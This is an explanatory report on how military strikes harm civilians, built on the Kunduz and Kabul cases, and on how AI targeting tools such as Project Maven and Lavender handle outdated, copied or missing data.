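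The ground commander ordered the strike believing that the Afghan convoy was near its objective and under fire. The convoy was about nine kilometres away and not under fire. The gunship's infrared camera had been following the convoy until the order came. The aircraft therefore had live pictures of both the convoy and the hospital, but the decision was based on radio descriptions from people who could see neither.

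One minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to a headquarters, where nobody acknowledged or plotted them. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said that the headquarters knew the hospital's position and had the no-strike list but did not realise that the coordinates matched, according to The Washington Times (2015). The crew could have sent the coordinates an hour earlier, which would have given the headquarters more time to check them.

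The first rounds hit the hospital at 2.08 am. At 2.19 an MSF representative telephoned an American special operations officer to say that it was under attack, and the officer told the operations centre. Staff there obtained the target's coordinates from the aircraft but thought it was attacking something further north. They asked the crew to confirm that nothing had hit the trauma centre to the south. The crew replied that all their fire had gone into a T-shaped building and its compound, which the staff did not recognise as a description of the hospital's main building. At 2.33 the officer, having checked the position with MSF, told the staff, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." They then called the ground commander, who asked the aircraft, through the controller, to stop firing. The crew fired their last round into the hospital at 2.37.

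About 60% of the firing therefore came after the first warning. The operations centre never ordered a ceasefire itself, and spent 14 minutes establishing whether the caller was right. Pausing the attack would have been better even if the caller was wrong, because the convoy was in no danger and the compound could not move. A credible doubt is enough to justify a pause, even before a mistake becomes apparent and the duty to cancel the attack applies. Red River Radio (2016) reported that the official account acknowledged that steps taken by several people in this period were "inadequate", while MSF maintained that the attack had lasted more than an hour.

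Investigators for U.S. Forces-Afghanistan concluded that both the ground commander and the aircraft commander had a duty to know that the compound was protected, and had the means to find out. They also found that the procedure for approving operations did not require anyone to consult the no-strike list. The military changed this within a month of the strike.

### Ten civilians in Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul airport, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. At a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, described the drone strike that American forces carried out three days later. In the 36 hours before the strike, American staff received more than 60 reports of further threats, some of them conflicting, which repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning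 of 29 August, up to six Reaper drones watched a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. A white Corolla pulled up there at 8.52 am.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports the New York Times's finding that the supposed safe house was the home of Ahmadi's boss, and that Ahmadi had gone there to collect the boss's laptop. McKenzie still maintained in September 2021 that the compound was definitely associated with ISIS-K, and said that rockets were fired from there at the airport the next day. According to the military's own documents, the launch site was about 200 metres away, and Times journalists identified the vehicle used to launch the rockets as a white Toyota. Analysts may well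 have applied an accurate warning about a white Toyota to the wrong car.

They followed that car for eight hours.

| What the drones showed | How analysts read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Someone collects a bag at the first compound | Explosives | A laptop |
| Men load containers into the boot | Explosives | Probably water |
| The car makes stops around the city | An "erratic route" to avoid surveillance | Ahmadi driving colleagues and running errands |
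| A man shuts the gate and somebody runs in the courtyard | Members of the plot | People at Ahmadi's home |

McKenzie said that over such a day "you begin to build probabilities". A small calculation shows how that can go wrong. An observation should change the odds that a driver is a bomber only by the ratio between how often bombers do such a thing and how often innocent drivers do it:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if bomber) ÷ P(observation if innocent)

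As an invented example, suppose that at breakfast the odds that the person being watched is a bomber are 1 to 19, a 5% chance. If aid workers load containers into cars as often as bombers do, seeing this should not change the odds, however many containers the analysts see. But if analysts wrongly treat each of ten ordinary acts as 1.5 times as likely if the person is a bomber, the odds are multiplied by about 58 and the chance rises to 75%. This is how confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief, can make a long observation worse than a short one.

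Much of the error was misreading, but some of it came from a missing fact. At 9.35 am the car parked at a compound that, as Central Command later learned, housed an office of the aid organisation. If the map had shown the office, the drive and the jugs would have had an obvious explanation. Lewis and Ilachinski note that studies of activity around a target tend to include threat locations and leave out civilian and humanitarian sites, which biases analysts towards seeing a threat.

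McKenzie said that this was "not a rushed strike", but also that there had been no time to study the pattern of life. Both statements are partly true, because the strike cell had watched the car all day but had hardly watched the place where the missile hit. At 4.51 pm the Corolla backed into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and the missile hit it two minutes later. Four related families lived around the courtyard, and some of the children had run out to greet Ahmadi.

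The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) confirmed that the strike killed three men and seven children. CBS News reported that Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the inquiry, found that one child was visible on the video two minutes before launch but nobody noticed in real time. Said thought the image was "100 per cent not obvious" to anyone not looking for a child, the NZ Herald reported. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the footage, which the Times had sued to obtain. It shows a blurry short figure in white beside a taller one in black about two and a half minutes before the explosion. One drone's picture shuddered about 21 seconds before the explosion, which suggests that the missile was launched then.

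These figures are consistent, since 150 seconds minus 21 is just over two minutes. During those two minutes before launch, the crew could have called off the strike by not firing. After launch, they had at most about 21 seconds to steer the missile elsewhere, and there was almost nowhere safe to send it in that neighbourhood. Children were walking in the street outside the walls, and someone in the courtyard opened the car's passenger door just before the blast.

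A third drone, which the military did not control, was also filming. Khan reports that the CIA operated it and that its video showed children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. The military's papers mention an additional drone but not the children. A CIA warning would have had to reach the strike cell within seconds, and nothing suggests that a channel for such a warning existed.

The case for firing at once was that a car bomb could have reached the airport perimeter within minutes, and that hitting a car parked behind walls endangered fewer passers-by than hitting a moving one. This would be a strong argument if the car had held a bomb and the attack had been due that afternoon. By then, one witness told investigators, new intelligence pointed to an attack the next day instead, but staff feared losing the car. With several drones overhead, they could have accepted some risk of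 losing it and watched the courtyard for another ten minutes, which would probably have shown a family coming home.

The Air Force Inspector General found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication failures. The Inspector General recommended better information sharing during a mission and a review of how staff check for civilians before a strike.

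### What a collateral damage estimate counts

The strike cell had tried to limit the harm. It set the missile's fuze so that the warhead would explode inside the car, and it assumed the walls would protect people in the street. These are the kinds of adjustment that a collateral damage estimate is meant to prompt. If such changes still leave something protected within reach, analysts go on to estimate casualties. In simplified form, this last step is a multiplication:

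expected casualties = floor area affected × people per unit of area × share of them likely to be hurt

Analysts take population density from standard figures for each type of building, with different values for day and night. Suppose a blast affects 300 square metres of housing, the standard figure is four people per 100 square metres, and half of those inside would be hurt. The estimate is then six casualties. If displaced relatives have moved in and tripled the number of residents, the true figure is 18, but the building looks the same from the air.

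The estimate does not count someone cycling past, because the method excludes unknown transient civilians. This is defensible as a rule for arithmetic, since any number for passing cyclists would be a guess. But it means that people may be in the street even when the estimate is zero, and that noticing them is left entirely to whoever is watching the screen at the end. The children in Kabul, however, lived at the house, so an estimate for an occupied house late in the afternoon should have included them.

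Lewis and Ilachinski make three criticisms of these estimates. An estimate describes the scene at one moment, and no standard process checks whether the scene has changed before the attack. It also relies on a statistical model of normal life, which war disrupts. And nobody adjusts the model using the actual results of strikes. They give the example of second strikes on the same target in Afghanistan, which some news reports had described as deliberate attacks on rescuers. Their analysis found that crews struck again because the first attack had not achieved its purpose, and that the estimate for the second strike failed to account for people who had run in to help in the few minutes since the first.

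The calculation also depends on who counts as a civilian. After the controller at Kunduz declared nine people hostile, an estimate of civilian deaths among them would have been zero by definition.

### How civilians come to harm

This last problem is central to CNA's research. Lewis and Ilachinski drew on years of work on strikes and shootings in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. In their summary they say this work covered several thousand incidents, but in the body of the study they say about 2,000. For the incidents in Afghanistan, they say they used operational records and, where it existed, information from the press and civil society.

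They divide accidental harm into two main kinds. In misidentification, attackers mistake civilians for a military target. They may misread someone's appearance or behaviour, or attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong person or place. In collateral damage, attackers strike a real military target and hurt civilians nearby. Attackers sometimes expect this harm and accept it, but in most of the cases that CNA reviewed they did not foresee it. In some cases, civilians were inside a building but nobody saw them when estimating the likely harm, or they arrived afterwards. In others, the weapon missed, its effects spread further than planned, or something at the target exploded.

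The Kunduz and Kabul strikes both count as misidentification under this scheme. In Kunduz, the gunship crew applied a description of one compound to another. In Kabul, analysts linked a warning to the wrong car and then misinterpreted its driver's behavior. If the car had really carried a bomb, the unnoticed children would have made the strike a case of unforeseen presence.

Mistaking civilians for the enemy and harming civilians near a valid target call for different remedies. Between 2006 and 2008, American and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, but the number of incidents kept rising. Commanders had assumed that they were hitting valid targets with civilians nearby. CNA found that in about half the cases the supposed target was itself civilian. A smaller bomb or a more accurate missile reduces harm to civilians near a valid target, but Lewis and Ilachinski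 write that a precision weapon has "no value in mitigating civilian harm" when attackers have mistaken civilians for the enemy.

They also found that the reason for an attack could go out of date. Troops under fire would call for air support, which the rules allow quickly in self-defence, and the attack would sometimes continue after the danger had passed. New guidance told forces to stop at that point unless they had separate approval, and civilian harm from air strikes fell. More broadly, CNA credits changes based on its 2009 analysis with a 20% fall in civilian harm in Afghanistan within the first year. Other things changed in the war at the same time, so this evidence is only suggestive. Where CNA could measure it, harm per operation also fell, which suggests that the drop in total harm was not simply the result of fewer operations.

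The framework explains how harm occurs better than how often each cause occurs, because Lewis and Ilachinski give few proportions apart from the Afghan figure of about half. A collection of known incidents will also miss strikes whose deaths nobody reported. These findings do not depend on Lewis and Ilachinski's proposals for AI alerts.

### The action plan of 2022

In August 2022 the Pentagon announced its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. As Khan describes it, the plan included a new system to reduce confirmation bias and the misidentification of targets, training on cognitive bias, and cells to assess civilian harm. It also added ways to respond to victims beyond condolence payments. The Pentagon told the Times that it had drawn on lessons from the Kabul strike.

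The plan also introduced regular reviews of the "civilian environment", its term for the people, buildings and services in an area where forces operate. Civilian environment teams, including specialists in intelligence, local society and infrastructure, would advise commanders. Targeting staff had always studied the enemy in detail, but much of what they knew about civilians came from looking around a proposed target. The plan called for studying the civilian side of a city before anyone proposed a strike there.

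Such a team could have marked the aid organisation's office in Kabul on the map, and it is well placed to notice slow changes such as a barracks becoming a school. It would have added little at Kunduz, where the military already knew about the hospital but failed to tell the crew. A review completed last week also cannot show who has just walked into a courtyard. The teams need enough people to keep their work current, and the Pentagon later cut its civilian-harm staff.

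Khan wrote that the Pentagon was still developing the policy in January 2023. Later that year, an American strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, and his sheep. The intended target was a senior al-Qaeda figure, but an American official later said "we are no longer confident we killed a senior AQ official", according to Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties.

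## How AI targeting software handles old and missing data, from 2017

American forces could put six drones and a team of analysts on one car in Kabul, but they could not watch everything that closely. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, they had more cameras in the air than trained people to review the footage. Some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing what they recorded, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. By 2019 the archive of drone footage from the Middle East exceeded 4 million hours, Nadibaidze and colleagues report. Satellites added to the backlog. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

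Video may show children walking into a building that the target database lists as a barracks, but it cannot be used to correct the database until a person or program reviews it.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began as an attempt to have software look through drone video. Much of what the public knows about its early years comes from a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The idea came from Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon. A colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen each time a certain object appeared in a drone video. The deputy defence secretary approved the project in April 2017.

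By the end of that year Maven's algorithms were running on drone video in Somalia, where special forces found them useless and disconnected them. The software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and a year later in Afghanistan it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book. There were also early successes, such as a raid in which an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran the same video through Maven, it detected the shepherd in under a second. In the Kabul courtyard, nobody noticed a similar late change in time.

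Google, an early partner, decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir then built a map that showed the detections alongside other intelligence, and this became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, as many as 267 in a day. All the American armed services now use Maven, and NATO has its own version. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary announced that it would become a permanent programme in the Pentagon's budget.

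Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that, in exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. This comparison measures efficiency and does not show whether the 20 would catch an out-of-date record that one of the 2,000 might have recognised.

### Four functions on one screen

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about military AI go wrong when critics attack "AI" in general, because a flaw in one type of system may not exist in another. Old data, for example, affects Maven's main functions in quite different ways.

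Maven began with image recognition. Computer-vision models search video and satellite images for objects, and a yellow box appears around each potential target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over this part of Maven in 2023, and its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes models that detect, identify and characterise objects in imagery. The models analyse the images themselves, so an old database entry does no harm at this stage. But a model can only assign labels that its developers have given it. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Manson recounts an early case in which Microsoft found finer distinctions too hard and cut the labels to two, people and vehicles, so a commander could not tell from the label whether a detected person was a child.

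Data fusion combines these detections with data from other sources. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, while the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* puts the figure at more than 150. The sources include radar, intercepted signals and documents, many of them from systems with incompatible formats. Cukor recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Fusion improves on that, but it also puts old data, such as an old description of a barracks, on the same map as a live drone picture.

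Maven can then propose aircraft and weapons for a given target and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can also have the system list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Ranking does not check whether the entries are correct. A school that the database lists as a naval headquarters will rank high because naval headquarters are important, while a real headquarters listed as a school will drop off the list. Errors that exaggerate a site's military value therefore tend to collect at the top.

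In an Air Force exercise, AI tools wrote ten strike plans in about eight seconds while human staff took 16 minutes to write three, but some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*.

Language models are the newest part of the software. In November 2024 Palantir announced it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes tools for analysing uploaded documents and for building assistants that draw on an organisation's own information. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson explains that the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in images. GZERO Media (2026) gives Manson's figures of about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them.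 The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use and turned to other companies, but a different model would do the same job with the same records.

### The databases underneath

For fixed targets, the most important of these records are in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* reports that MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. When the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, it still named MIDB as the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists.

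*Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that MIDB could not meet current needs. The database was too small to store everything forces needed to know, could not use machine learning, and held no publicly available information, such as a school's website. It could track the organisation and position of enemy units only in a static manner. Hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations tools still drew on it, and DIA planned no major upgrade because it was building a replacement.

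DIA began work on that replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), in 2018. Route Fifty's *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (2019) describes a plan to automate much of the manual work and handle far more data. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* reports that DIA later said MARS was on track to be fully working in early 2026, after which DIA would retire MIDB. According to the doctrine of April 2026, however, both systems are in use and authoritative targeting data still comes from MIDB. The complete switch is years behind schedule.

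MARS is newer than MIDB, but that alone will not keep its records current. DIA wanted to lift MIDB's limits on who may change a record and let anyone in defence intelligence add or update one in MARS. GAO found it unclear how DIA would check all these changes in time. An analyst who noticed a playground could correct the entry directly, but someone who was mistaken could also introduce an error. GAO also reported that the technology for automatic data entry was immature, and that DIA might struggle to validate the algorithms in a way analysts could follow. Its one formal recommendation was that DIA draw up a proper plan for consulting the people who would use the system.

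How outdated the records are depends a good deal on where the United States expects to fight. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that in the mid-2010s some target data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea deteriorated, the intelligence agencies began updating outdated records on several thousand targets there. Even with new satellite images and other intelligence, updating the critical information took more than a year. These accounts come from unnamed officials, not an audit, but they are consistent with what CIA director George Tenet told Congress in 1999, that database maintenance was among the first things to suffer when resources were tight.

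By Manson's figure of 5,000 targets a day, software can now process in a day or so about as many targets as the agencies took more than a year to update in the North Korean effort. Faster processing does not speed up the slow part of the work, which is finding out what is actually at each place.

### When records merge

Suppose an analyst recorded a building as a barracks seven years ago, a reviewer reopened the entry last spring, and a fusion program copied it onto a map this morning. The entry now has three dates. The oldest is the one that matters, because that was the last time anyone established what the building was for. If the merge keeps only the newest date, the seven-year-old description will appear to date from today.

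In its documentation for Maven, Palantir promises "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". Synchronised here means that all users see the same map, but the information on it can vary in age. A vehicle that a drone detected ten seconds ago can appear next to a building label from an earlier decade.

Targeting data can keep its dates. The target packages that the 18th Airborne Corps sent to Ukraine often included a time stamp, according to Kraus, and a sighting of a truck would be nearly useless without one. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has explained publicly how Maven shows the age of a building's label. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information, officials told the Los Angeles Times, but Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it.

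To simplify sharing, DIA planned a "thin" data model with roughly ten tags for each data set that MARS exchanges with other systems. A short list of tags is sensible when hundreds of old programs have to read the data. But if the tags don't include the date of the last observation and the original source, a program that receives the data may be unable to recover them.

A missing source can lead to double counting. Say that two feeds describe the same building as military. Each is reliable enough for its report to favour "military" over "civilian" by 9 to 1, and before either report arrived the odds were even. If the feeds are independent, the program may multiply:

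odds = 1 × 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, which is a probability of 81/82, or 98.8%

If both feeds copied their label from one old database entry, the second adds no information, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the probability is 90% rather than 98.8%. On a list of 1,000 such buildings, that means about 100 mistakes instead of about 12.

Even the 90% applies only to the day when the analyst made the entry. Let c be the chance that the building's use has changed since then, and suppose that one changed building in ten is military. Then

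P(military now) = 0.9 × (1 − c) + 0.1 × c

If the analyst knows only that the entry is seven years old, c might be about 7%, and the result is 84%. If a recent satellite photograph shows a new wall and a playground, the analyst might put c at 80%, and the result falls to 26%. A program that ignores both the copying and the date will still display 98.8%.

More copies make the error larger. Five feeds repeating the same entry would give 99.998% under the same multiplication. A platform with 179 inputs may therefore have no better grounds for a conclusion than one with three, and a user needs to know how many inputs come from separate observations.

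Engineers who combine position estimates from several sensors can handle this cautiously with a method called covariance intersection. It treats the overlap between two estimates as unknown, so two identical estimates come out no more certain than one. However, it undervalues sensors that really are independent. It suits quantities such as position or speed, but for a label such as "barracks", the system needs a record of where each copy came from. The odds in this example are invented, and Palantir has not published how Maven weighs overlapping sources. American reviewers made the same mistake in 1999, before the software existed, when they checked the coordinates of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade against a database that held the same coordinates.

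### What a blank on the map means

Nadibaidze and colleagues note that Maven's map can show no-strike zones as blue boxes. A building may lack a blue box because somebody checked it and found no protected use, or because nobody has checked it. If the map has no separate mark for unchecked buildings, the user cannot tell which.

Database designers outside the military use the term "closed-world assumption" for reading a blank as a "no". The assumption works for an airline's passenger list, because the airline knows everyone who has bought a ticket, but it is unsafe for a map of civilian life in a foreign country. The alternative is to store "yes", "no" or "unknown", and to show the user when a value is unknown.

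A missing database entry is better evidence that a building has no protected civilian use where analysts have searched more thoroughly. If one proposed target in ten has such a use, an unmarked target has about a 1% chance of being protected in a capital city where the database marks 90% of protected places. The chance rises to about 8% in a small town where it marks only 20% of them. Under American no-strike procedures, analysts without a target list search the smallest places last, so a missing entry is probably least reliable there.

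The cause of a gap can make it more misleading. Statisticians distinguish data that is missing by chance from data that is missing for a reason connected with what they want to measure. An enemy who hides missile launchers under bridges produces the second kind. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". The launchers that a commander most wants to find leave few traces, while a naval base that has stood behind the same wall for 30 years probably has a complete entry with coordinates, images and a function. If planners need 1,000 targets quickly, documented buildings are the easiest way to fill the list, and slow change is a particular danger for these buildings.

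Poor connections can also leave units with old or missing data. MARS is a web-based system, and GAO warned that units near the fighting might not have the bandwidth to use it. A unit that loses its connection has only the last copy it received. Routine deletion sometimes creates gaps too. When Maven's developers tried to build a program for finding submarines, they discovered that P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives at the end of each mission.

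When a feed stops sending data, a program can drop it, mark it as missing, or keep using the last value. Keeping the last value gives the smoothest display but is the most misleading option. Medical researchers have often done this for patients who left a drug trial, carrying forward each patient's last measurement. Statisticians objected that patients often leave because their condition has changed, which makes the last measurement a poor guide to their present condition. The evidence is from medicine, but the reasoning also applies to a street where the drone link failed because fighting had broken out. The last clear picture shows the street before the fighting, and families may since have gone indoors or moved to another building.

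### A position without a sighting

A moving target's recorded position can go out of date within minutes. If a drone loses sight of a missile launcher, tracking software can estimate where it has gone:

estimated position = last position + speed × time since last sighting

Estimating a vehicle's position from its last known speed is reasonable when it is hidden for a few seconds behind a row of trees. After 18 minutes, a launcher that was doing 40 kilometres an hour could be 12 kilometres away. If its crew turned into a yard after three minutes, it has travelled only two kilometres, and the estimated position is ten kilometres too far down the road. A missile fired at that position would land where the launcher has never been, and an estimate of the civilians nearby would cover the wrong neighbourhood.

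Well-designed tracking software also calculates how uncertain the position is, and the uncertainty grows until the next sighting. If the launcher may have turned in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 450 square kilometres after 18 minutes. An operator who sees only a dot on the screen can't tell how large that area is. Civilian air traffic control displays can mark a track as "coasting" to show that radar has lost the aircraft and the computer is extrapolating its position.

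Manson told Democracy Now! that American staff identified what they took to be a Russian mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. Either the launcher had stayed roughly where it was or somebody had kept track of it. The case makes fast targeting look good, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a target drives off unseen.

### Models trained on another place

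An image-recognition model can be out of date even when the image it analyses is new. Its developers train it on thousands of labelled examples, and if the world no longer resembles those examples, its performance drops. When the United States began helping Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were not ready for snow or tanks, and they had difficulty recognising Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The Americans gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

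In both cases people noticed the problem and had engineers on call. Such problems are harder to notice when the model's reported confidence stays high. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force test of an experimental recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

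A fusion program that used the 90% without correcting it would enter odds of 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3. Combining those odds with one independent report at 9 to 1 would give a probability of 98.8% instead of the correct 75%.

Most published accuracy figures for military image recognition are now out of date. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives one of the earliest, and the reviews of Manson's book give several more.

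| Where | Conditions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First combat trials | One week in; people, vehicles and types of building | About 80% accurate | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia, from 2017 | Drone video | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | Dusty yellow ground | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | Models from Afghanistan, thick green jungle | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
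| Ukraine | Long after Maven's introduction there | Ten false detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

The first two rows may measure different things, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other. A model can label most real vehicles correctly and still draw many boxes around rocks. At ten false detections per square kilometre, a search of 100 square kilometres produces 1,000 of them. If the area holds 50 real vehicles and the model finds 45, it has found 90% of the vehicles, but only about 4% of its boxes contain one, and analysts have to throw out the rest. A comparison with people doing the same task is easier to interpret. In tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%.

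Newer statements are more favourable and less specific. In 2024 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said that its models "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), he reported millions of detections a day, an 80% improvement in the models' time lag, and two models that had passed a new accreditation process. He said nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, but gave the models' speed as the best measure of the year. In 2026 the agency invited companies to have their models validated in a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). This process could produce the missing accuracy figures if the agency published the results with the season, terrain and sensor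 angle.

Experts disagree about how much of a problem remains. Modern War Institute's *Autonomy Papers* (2026) say that algorithms can examine more than people can, though not necessarily more accurately. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) calls computer vision mature and blames slow adoption. SCSP has a fair point, especially about gradual change, because software that compares images of the same place over time could notice a new wall around a former barracks when no analyst has looked for years. But such software detects only differences from a baseline image. If a school opened in 2017 and the baseline dates from 2018, the school's playground is already in the baseline, so the software won't report it as a change.

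### Old labels in new sentences

A language model's answer can draw on its training data, which ends on a certain date, or on documents that a user or another program supplies. Either can be out of date. If a target folder contains a seven-year-old report that describes a building as a barracks, a model asked for a short brief may write "The site is a barracks," omitting the date and presenting an old observation as current. Researchers would not call this a hallucination, because the model has not made anything up.

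Wood and colleagues note that companies advertise language models for producing clear and concise briefings. Concision is part of the problem, because a model shortening a long entry can easily cut the dates, sources and expressions of doubt. Language models are known to make this kind of error in civilian uses. The Pentagon has not published a test of how Maven's language tools handle out-of-date records.

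Manson describes a safeguard in which the model checks its answer before showing it to the user. This may catch an invented coordinate, since it is not in the folder, but an old label that is in the folder will pass if the model has nothing else to compare it with. Manson also mentions that language models tend to agree with the person asking. For example, an officer who asks for a list of barracks in a district has already suggested what the buildings are.

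The same models could be good at finding out-of-date labels. A model given the whole folder and instructed to look for contradictions could compare a recent photograph with the description, or detect that every source repeats the same entry. It would still need access to the evidence. An analyst's 2019 remark about changes at the Minab site was in a tool with no link to the official database, so a model working only from the official record would not have had access to it.

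## Predicted locations and civilian counts in Gaza from 2023

Israel's air war in Gaza relied heavily on data that placed particular men at home and on counts of the people around them. Both can be wrong within the hour, whereas a database entry for a barracks can stay correct for decades.

On 7 October 2023, the Palestinian group Hamas led an attack on southern Israel that killed up to 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. At 1 pm that day, Israel's military leaders authorised mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters in Gaza and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Kingsley (2024) revealed the order in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, after a New York Times team reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymously. The military accepts that its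 rules changed but maintains that its methods were lawful. Within days the air force had worked through much of its list of vetted targets, and intelligence officers had to find new targets quickly. Most units were looking for individual low-ranking militants.

### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Most of what the public knows about the software comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) draws on six of them. They described a program that gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied group. The program learns what known members have in common and looks for the same features in everyone else. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. One of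 the six, a senior officer Abraham calls B., said the list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at its peak.

About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then approved the lists for automatic use, and B. began spending about 20 seconds on each name, only to check that it belonged to a man. On days with too few targets, B. said, officers lowered the threshold. The 90% figure may not have applied to the longer lists, because a lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely.

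The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this. In a reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it does not use any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that staff regularly update the database and verify its data, and that nobody may treat a person as a target just because the database lists them.

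Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation that is hard to reconcile with the denial. In it, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, publicly described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rated people in Gaza by their suspected links to militants. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. However, the accounts of how staff used Lavender in late 2023 rest on anonymous testimony.

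Kingsley's sources described Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, and said that checks varied between units. Some officers would confirm a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Both accounts could be partly true, since some units may have ignored the policy in the first chaotic weeks.

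Sources also disagree somewhat about how the program works. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes a model in which people define the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds everyone who fits. The Unit 8200 officer's tool, by contrast, used positive-unlabelled learning, which starts with a list of suspected members and a much larger group whose status nobody has established, so the program has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in similar ways to militants. One source added that the training data had included civil defence workers.

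Some of the reported mistakes came from outdated information. B. said that Lavender's most common error was to mark a son, a brother or a stranger to whom a militant had given his phone. One source asked whether a man who had left Hamas still counted as an operative. Six officers told Kingsley that the databases sometimes held outdated data, which contradicts the IDF's description of them as regularly updated and verified.

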